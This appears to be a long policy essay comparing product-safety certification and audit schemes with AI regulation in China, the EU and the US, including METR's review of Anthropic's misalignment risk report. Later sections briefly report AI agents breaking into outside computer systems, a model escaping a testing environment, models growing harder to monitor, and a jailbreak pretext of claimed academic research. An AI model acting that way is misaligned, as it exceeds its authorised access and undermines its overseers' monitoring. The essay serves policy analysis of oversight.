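But a certifier that does not look at invoices or implants is unlikely to come across such evidence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later because nobody had shown that TÜV Rheinland had any warning signs. In 2020 the same court held in another PIP case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and it sent the case back to a lower court.

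French courts also disagreed with each other. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court quashed that decision in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent. TÜV Rheinland has always said that it was a victim of PIP's fraud and that it did what the law required. The Court of Justice largely supports the second claim, which is as much a criticism of the directive's requirements as a defence of the company.

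### Reporters' tests with sham devices

PIP deceived its certifier, but reporters have also tested whether notified bodies would approve a bad product whose flaws were not hidden. In 2012, reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a company and an artificial hip. The file described a design much like a metal hip that its maker had recalled after it failed early in many patients. The reporters approached notified bodies in several countries, and at least one was ready to approve the design.

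In 2014 Jet Schouten, a reporter for the Dutch television programme *Radar*, prepared a file for a vaginal mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs. She used a piece of netting from a bag of mandarins as the sample. Three certifiers indicated that the product could get a certificate.

Neither fake device received a certificate, and a full assessment might have exposed them. The reporters were looking for lenient bodies, so their results don't show how a typical body behaves. But a dishonest maker would look for a lenient body too, and a certificate from even the most lenient body is valid throughout the EU.

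### Boeing's own inspectors

American aviation law lets an aircraft manufacturer's own staff do part of the certifying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it authorises selected Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing pays them and manages their careers. The US House transportation committee found in its 2020 report on the 737 MAX that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

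The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but it still relied on one sensor at a time. Key FAA officials did not know about the change. False sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

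The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while American commercial flying became extremely safe, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The FAA's mistake was to delegate more work than it could supervise and to depend on Boeing to tell it which changes mattered. In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for managers to interfere with the authorised employees and gave the FAA a say in choosing them.

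### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how often ordinary audits fail and whether changing the auditor's incentives would help, which scandals don't show. It reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

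Heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant or cut off its electricity. Despite these rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost up to 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements.

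The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half to go through a reformed system, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors. In the reformed system:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
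- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to check some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors under the ordinary system. They found that 29% of those plants' audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very good result. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did.

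Auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass under the reformed system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution when someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them, so the improvement did not come from more honest auditors joining.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

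The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. With higher pay but no back-checks, auditors could still take bribes, and back-checks do less good if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to be rehired. Back-checks also work better against auditors who cheat repeatedly. If each reading has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, the chance that at least one of ten falsified readings is repeated is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

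The results come from one state and mostly from textile factories, and the researchers caution that they may not apply to other sectors or countries. A regulator also could not copy the method everywhere. It worked because the law set a numerical limit and a second team could repeat the reading at the same pipe. Checking an auditor's opinion that a company manages its risks well would be much harder.

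### What ISO certificates measure

Many certificates rest on that kind of opinion. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover how companies manage quality (ISO 9001), their effect on the environment (ISO 14001) and safety at work (ISO 45001). They require a company to set goals, assign responsibilities, keep records and correct mistakes. ISO 14001 sets no emissions limit of its own, so two factories with very different emissions can both be certified.

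These standards encourage box-ticking, which means producing the required documents without doing what they are supposed to show. A factory might have a signed record of a fire drill that never took place, or an AI developer might write a risk register the week before an audit and never open it again. Box-ticking doesn't always require lying, since the developer in the second example did write the register.

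Researchers comparing certified companies with others have nevertheless found gains. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) matched California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

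*Covenants with Weak Swords*, by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their air pollution more than those without certificates, even after controlling for each facility's past emissions and violations. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel later studied OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001. Certified workplaces were already safer before certification, but their injuries and illnesses also fell by about 20% afterwards.

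So companies with a process certificate can show real improvement. It is less clear how much of the improvement the certificate causes, because managers who apply for one may be planning other reforms as well. These companies also volunteered, and a mandatory scheme would include reluctant ones that have more reason to comply only on paper. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) compared facilities that already had ISO 14001 certificates. Those that had implemented the standard thoroughly performed better on pollution than those that had done so superficially, though a customer would have seen the same certificate from both.

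### The EU's answer for medical devices

In 2017, two months after the *Schmitt* judgment, the EU adopted a stricter regulation on medical devices. At least once every five years, notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer whose quality system they supervise, and must test samples. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials matches the number of finished products. At PIP, that check would have meant comparing purchases of NuSil gel with the number of implants. The lead auditor normally has to change after three years, and a manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment.

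The regulation therefore includes something like Gujarat's back-checks, but not its random assignment or central payment, so manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. The Gujarat auditors had also faced a three-year limit, which had little effect on their honesty.

The stricter rules caused long delays. Every notified body had to apply for a new designation, and only about 20 had one when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year later than planned. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Many waited more than a year, and some withdrew products that sold in small numbers, including devices for children with heart defects. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for others. Until then, many devices can stay on sale with certificates from the old system. In December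 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation.

A mandatory AI test could face the same shortage of qualified assessors. There are far fewer developers of leading AI models than makers of medical devices, so testing only their models might be manageable. Testing every service built on those models would come closer to the shortage seen with medical devices.

### When an AI developer certifies itself

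A small project by Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, described in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), showed the difference between reading documents and testing a system. They rebuilt an AI system that guesses emotions from people's faces, used in an art installation where the film changes with the viewer's expression. They then assessed its reliability and fairness, two of the six topics in a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

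The original documentation reported only the model's accuracy, which was about 54% in the rebuilt version. When the researchers tested it, its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%. Spreading its confidence evenly across the four emotions it could choose from would have given 25%. An outside assessor who read only the documentation would have missed this.

The assessment led the researchers to add training data, label the photographs by age, sex and race, and redesign the model. Its accuracy rose to 68%, above the minimum of 60%, and its confidence to 79%. But it was right only 46% of the time for people aged 70 and over. The researchers had found no more photographs of this group and did not consider it the installation's main audience, so they disclosed the weakness and passed their own system on fairness.

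That may well be a reasonable decision for an art installation, but the people who built the system also decided which failures mattered. An independent assessor might have required a warning for older visitors or refused a pass on fairness. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that a third party would have added validation, and that their result does not amount to compliance with the EU's AI Act.

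### What METR added to Anthropic's risk report

Large AI developers have begun to let outsiders check their safety assessments. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report concluding that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

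The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

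A pass/fail verdict would have hidden this disagreement, because both sides would have passed the models. But the reason the risk is low matters for the next model. If it is low because the models have limited ability, it will rise as models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

The review was still closer to a check of paperwork than to a back-check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

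METR soon got better access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Under the new terms, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

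Closer access led to a sharper disagreement over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version expressed less certainty and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

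The public cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. That may be true, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

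METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, so it did not have the financial conflict that compromised auditors in Gujarat. But it still depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes METR's own warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

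*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has close social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The lack of independent authority is the most serious problem. METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic in public despite the social ties, but it could not insist on the check that Anthropic dropped, and it cannot stop a release.

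### Which features of an audit does the evidence support?

The best-supported safeguard is a repeat measurement of the product itself by someone the firm did not choose. This was part of the set of reforms that worked in Gujarat, and TÜV Rheinland never arranged it at PIP. It would be fairly cheap for a chatbot. Suppose a laboratory reports that a chatbot refused 290 of 300 dangerous requests. Some weeks later, a regulator could open an ordinary account and resend a random sample of those requests to check whether the version on sale behaves like the one the laboratory tested.

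There is also good evidence for having someone other than the firm choose and pay the tester, though only as part of the same package. Developers could pay a levy into a central fund, and the regulator could assign laboratories at random. This requires enough competent laboratories to choose from, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no established system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. That would increase the supply of evaluators, but in a partnership of this kind the developer still chooses the evaluator.

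The evidence for giving auditors a legal right to inspect records and arrive unannounced is weaker, because it comes from individual cases. PIP's invoices and Anthropic's withheld examples both contained information that a fixed product test might not have revealed. The right has to come from law, because otherwise the firm could narrow the audit when it becomes inconvenient. Accreditation and compulsory rotation look less useful by themselves, since Gujarat's auditors had to renew their certificates and change clients, yet many of their reports were false.

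Certification works well only when there is something definite to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies rarely make claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A minimum conformance test would supply such a claim for the hazards it covers, and a second laboratory could repeat the test. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came instead from experts who read internal evidence and judged whether it supported the company's argument.

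## Which AI rules in force set a pass mark?

Of the EU, the United States and China, only China has numerical pass marks for chatbots that serve the public, set in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English translation of the standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). About 40 organisations drafted it, including government institutes, universities and companies that sell the kind of services it covers, such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

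### What the Chinese test involves

The standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups:

- Eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or occupation.
- Five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
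- Seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy and endangering someone's health.
- Two faults that matter in sensitive uses such as medical information, namely serious inaccuracy and answers that don't help.

The company providing the service writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that could draw out such content. The bank must cover every language the service supports, and images, audio and video if the service produces them. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides how to divide the remaining 870.

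People read the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. An automated check, using keywords or a text classifier, covers a random sample of the same size. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The test also covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. A sample of 300 still leaves a good deal of statistical uncertainty.

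The standard also sets pass marks for training data. A company may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

The company must update all its question banks at least once a month. It must also repeat the safety assessment after an "important" update to the model, but the standard does not define which updates are important.

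A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still meet the 90% mark, and an answer that incites terrorism counts the same as one that leaks a trade secret. The mark applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't reach 90% by adding an output filter. A separate requirement obliges the company to monitor what users type.

The standard's biggest weakness is that each company writes its own questions. It sets the number of questions, the topics and the pass mark, but not the difficulty. One company could ask its chatbot 50 blunt questions about separatism that any Chinese model would refuse, while a rival asks 50 subtle ones. Both might score 96%, but the scores would not be comparable. In the EU's toy test, by contrast, every laboratory pulls the teddy bear's eye with the same force.

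The test also does not require anyone to try to trick the model. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, analyzed the 2024 draft in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* and pointed out that a model could pass and still give a forbidden answer if a user claimed to need it for academic research. The test method in the final version has no jailbreaks either. Bit Wise added that such simple tricks did not work on Chinese chatbots on the market, partly because companies also filter what users type and often end a chat after a refusal.

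### How political is the test?

Many of the items concern political content. The group on socialist core values is listed first and requires the most blocked keywords, at least 200 for each risk. The questions that a model should refuse need only cover this group and discrimination. Bit Wise concluded that political censorship was the main point of the draft, and the final version keeps the same emphasis.

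The questions that a model should answer must also cover political subjects, including China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese history would fail. A company therefore has to train its model to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than training it to avoid them.

The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. An earlier technical document, the basis for the standard, did tell developers to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these dangers, and the 2024 draft omitted the passage.

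China's standard shows that a government can set pass marks for chatbots and that companies can work with them. It provides little evidence about whether the same method would work for dangers such as helping someone make a nerve agent. Censors can tolerate a few failures because they also filter chats and delete posts afterwards, but a pass mark that allowed 15 nerve agent recipes would be much harder to defend.

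### Which parts are binding?

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so nothing in it is legally binding by itself. The main text contains the requirements, including the 90% mark, and two appendices are "for reference". The main text also requires refusing questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and answering all others, but it sets no numerical threshold for this.

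A reference appendix contains the 95% and 5% marks, the size of the question banks, the sample sizes of 1,000 and 300, and the monthly update schedule. The list of 31 risks is also in a reference appendix, although the 90% mark cannot be applied without it. A company could in principle meet the requirements in the main text with a different refusal test.

The standard has practical force because of a filing procedure run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. According to its introduction, the standard supports this filing process. A company submits its question banks, blocked keywords and data-labelling rules, along with a report on its own assessment.

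Bit Wise reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the company then creates test accounts so that provincial officials can try the chatbot before release. The article draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. The CAC doesn't publish what it tests, but everyone interviewed expected political content to be the top priority.

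Meeting the published marks is therefore not enough. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, said that provincial regulators often wanted higher scores than the draft standard required. It advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase has a commercial reason to make the process sound demanding, and a NetEase company helped draft the final standard. Other firms also prepare chatbots for the test.

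The rules may also be less strict in practice. Companies run the published tests themselves, and Bit Wise cited an anonymous technology worker who thought companies could conceal training data that broke the rules. In the introduction to its translation, CSET says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given fierce competition and how quickly companies release new models.

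### Is filing a licence?

Scholars disagree about whether firms in China need regulators' approval before launching a model. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, reported that lawyers had observed many firms now only having to register their security assessments with local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), without getting a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun treating registration more like licensing, because they didn't accept a registration until they were satisfied with the model's safety.

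The two accounts may partly describe different procedures. China has an older registration for algorithms, which the lawyers considered largely a formality, and a newer, much harder filing for large public models. Sheehan's description fits the evidence better for the newer procedure. If officials can try a chatbot before launch and keep it offline until they are satisfied, their acceptance is in effect a licence. But the interviews are more than two years old and sometimes contradicted each other, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline it and reduce companies' costs.

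By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed China's national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local regulators had also registered 435 applications that call an already filed model. These applications go through a lighter procedure that builds on the assessment of the underlying model, so one demanding review can support many products.

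These totals don't show how strict the filing is. The CAC publishes only successes, and a company that doesn't satisfy it can keep trying, so there is no failure rate to calculate. The totals do show that the regulator can process hundreds of services a year, which matters given the long queues for medical device certificates in the EU.

In China, a company that reaches the published minimum marks still needs approval from officials, who have discretion to refuse and use tests the company hasn't seen. This makes the result harder to game, but it also makes an unfair refusal harder to challenge.

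### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules follow the same method as the law on toys, with essential requirements, harmonised standards, conformity assessment and a CE mark.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its maker intends it for a listed sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or marking exams. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because an employer could paste CVs into it. But a CV-screening service built on the same model and sold to employers generally has to meet the high-risk rules.

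For most of the listed uses, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. Systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features may need to be assessed by a notified body, particularly if the maker hasn't fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that already applies to the product.

Article 9 of the Act does require the maker to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The firm selling the CV screener might decide in advance that the screener's ranking must agree with experienced recruiters' choices in 90% of cases, and that its error rate for women must be within two percentage points of its rate for men. The firm would then have set its own pass mark. An inspector could later argue that 90% was too low for decisions about people's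 jobs, but would have no number in the law to cite.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. Most rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the CV screener, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

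The delay was partly because standards were missing. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The two bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August. The Commission wants standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

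Only one harmonised AI standard, EN 18286, has legal effect. It covers the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in July, and the European Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

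EN 18286, like ISO 9001, sets requirements for a company's quality management system. It doesn't set a maximum error rate for the company's products. A firm that meets the standard gains a presumption of conformity only for the legal requirements it covers, mainly the duty to have a quality management system. The standards on accuracy and robustness, where a pass mark would fit best, are still in development.

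The drafting of EU standards for AI also remains controversial. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to secure more openness from the bodies that write them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

### General-purpose models in the EU

Developers of general-purpose models have different duties, which have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to document the model, give information to firms that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data, but none of these duties involves a safety test. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of them.

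Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group, and so has the extra duties, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A model above this threshold can still go on sale.

The developer of such a model must evaluate it using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. If tests show that a model gives an amateur real help with a biological weapon, the developer has to reduce that risk. But the Act doesn't specify which questions the testers should ask, or how much help a model may give.

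This was partly a choice and partly a result of timing. EU legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models while they were already negotiating the Act, and there was no equivalent of EN 71-1 to refer to. They set broad duties and left the detail to later documents. Other product laws do the same, but the later documents for general-purpose models still don't include a harmonised standard.

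### What the Code of Practice gives a signatory

Article 40 provides for harmonised standards, and developers of general-purpose models who followed them would be presumed to comply with the requirements the standards cover. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write these standards, according to European Parliament Research. Developers have a Code of Practice instead. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must encourage and help draw up such codes.

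Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a developer has to write criteria for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must cover cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each danger, it normally defines risk levels by what the model can do, then tests which level the model has reached. It promises to release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report with its reasons. In many cases outside evaluators must test the model too.

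This comes closer to a pass mark than Article 55 does, because the developer commits in advance to a condition for release. But developers can set different conditions. One might treat a model as too dangerous if it helps a biology student reproduce a known pathogen, while another might do so only if it helps a trained team make a new one. Both could follow the Code, even though the same model could fail the first developer's criteria and pass the second's.

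Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission has said it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another adequate way.

The Code still gives less protection than a presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes that presumption as unique to harmonised standards, though common specifications under Article 41 would also give it. For example, the AI Office might doubt that a developer tested its model properly for cyberattacks. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard covering such tests, the AI Office would have to show that the model broke the law anyway. A developer that has signed the Code can cite it as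 good evidence of compliance, but the law doesn't require the AI Office to presume compliance.

This matters for proposals to turn the Code into a set of tests. If passing a short test in a harmonised standard gave developers a full presumption of conformity, they could cite that presumption against any regulator who later found a danger the test had missed.

### How the EU has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, The Next Web). It can order an evaluation when a developer's documents leave doubts about compliance or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, but the law doesn't require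 it to evaluate every model before release.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints.

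Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not answering.

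The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents from leading laboratories broke into outside computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

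Euronews also asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Many of the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, and a company may not yet have released a model it is still testing. A mandatory test before sale would have the same gap, because a model can do damage before its developer submits it for testing.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. Its questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Because it has mostly gathered information so far, nobody knows how much evidence it would need to take a model off the market.

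Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. That criticism is fair, but a pass mark would solve only part of the problem. If developers ran the test and reported their own scores, the AI Office would still have to trust the results.

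### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

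The framework must include the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses these thresholds, not California, but it must comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer may relax a threshold if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore do little to stop developers from backing away from promises to pause, as Anthropic and others have done.

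New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless federal law overrides it first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a condition for release that included no number or test. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this condition and brought the law much closer to California's. Developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

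California and New York also regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California prohibits companies from letting these chatbots talk to users without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. New York requires a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Both laws are management-based rules for services, and neither sets a share of test conversations that a chatbot must handle safely.

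Illinois has gone further and, since August 2025, has banned companies from offering therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with conditions, keeping records. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Under this law a chatbot can't qualify as a therapist, however well it does in tests. A ban is simple to enforce and hard to game, but it also keeps out safe and useful products. A pass mark would let such products in, if someone could design a good enough test of therapy.

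### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December, the White House set dates for the first steps, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

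The companies will therefore choose their own auditors, a month before the standards are due. Letting companies choose their auditors was a large part of the problem in Gujarat. The phrase "internal controls" suggests an audit of how a company manages risk, which would be closer to EN 18286 than to China's refusal test. The White House has not yet published the standards, so they could still include a test of the models.

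The Accord has no legal penalty for companies that miss a deadline, but the federal government has other powers, such as issuing export control orders, as it did against Fable 5.

### Who tests, and what happens after a failure

| Rule | Who tests | Against what | What failing leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: filing for public chatbots | The company, then the regulator or an agency acting for it | Published marks of 90%, 95% and 5%, then the regulator's unpublished tests | The regulator withholds acceptance, and the company can adjust the model and try again |
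| EU: high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the maker, sometimes a notified body | Broad legal requirements, with thresholds that the maker chooses | The maker may not sell the system; authorities can order a withdrawal or impose a fine |
| EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, often with outside evaluators under the Code; the AI Office can also evaluate | Broad legal duties and, for signatories of the Code, the developer's own criteria | The Commission can require changes, restrict or recall the model, or impose a fine |
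| California: large frontier developers | The developer | Its own published framework | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: large frontier developers, from January 2027 | The developer | Its own published framework | A penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
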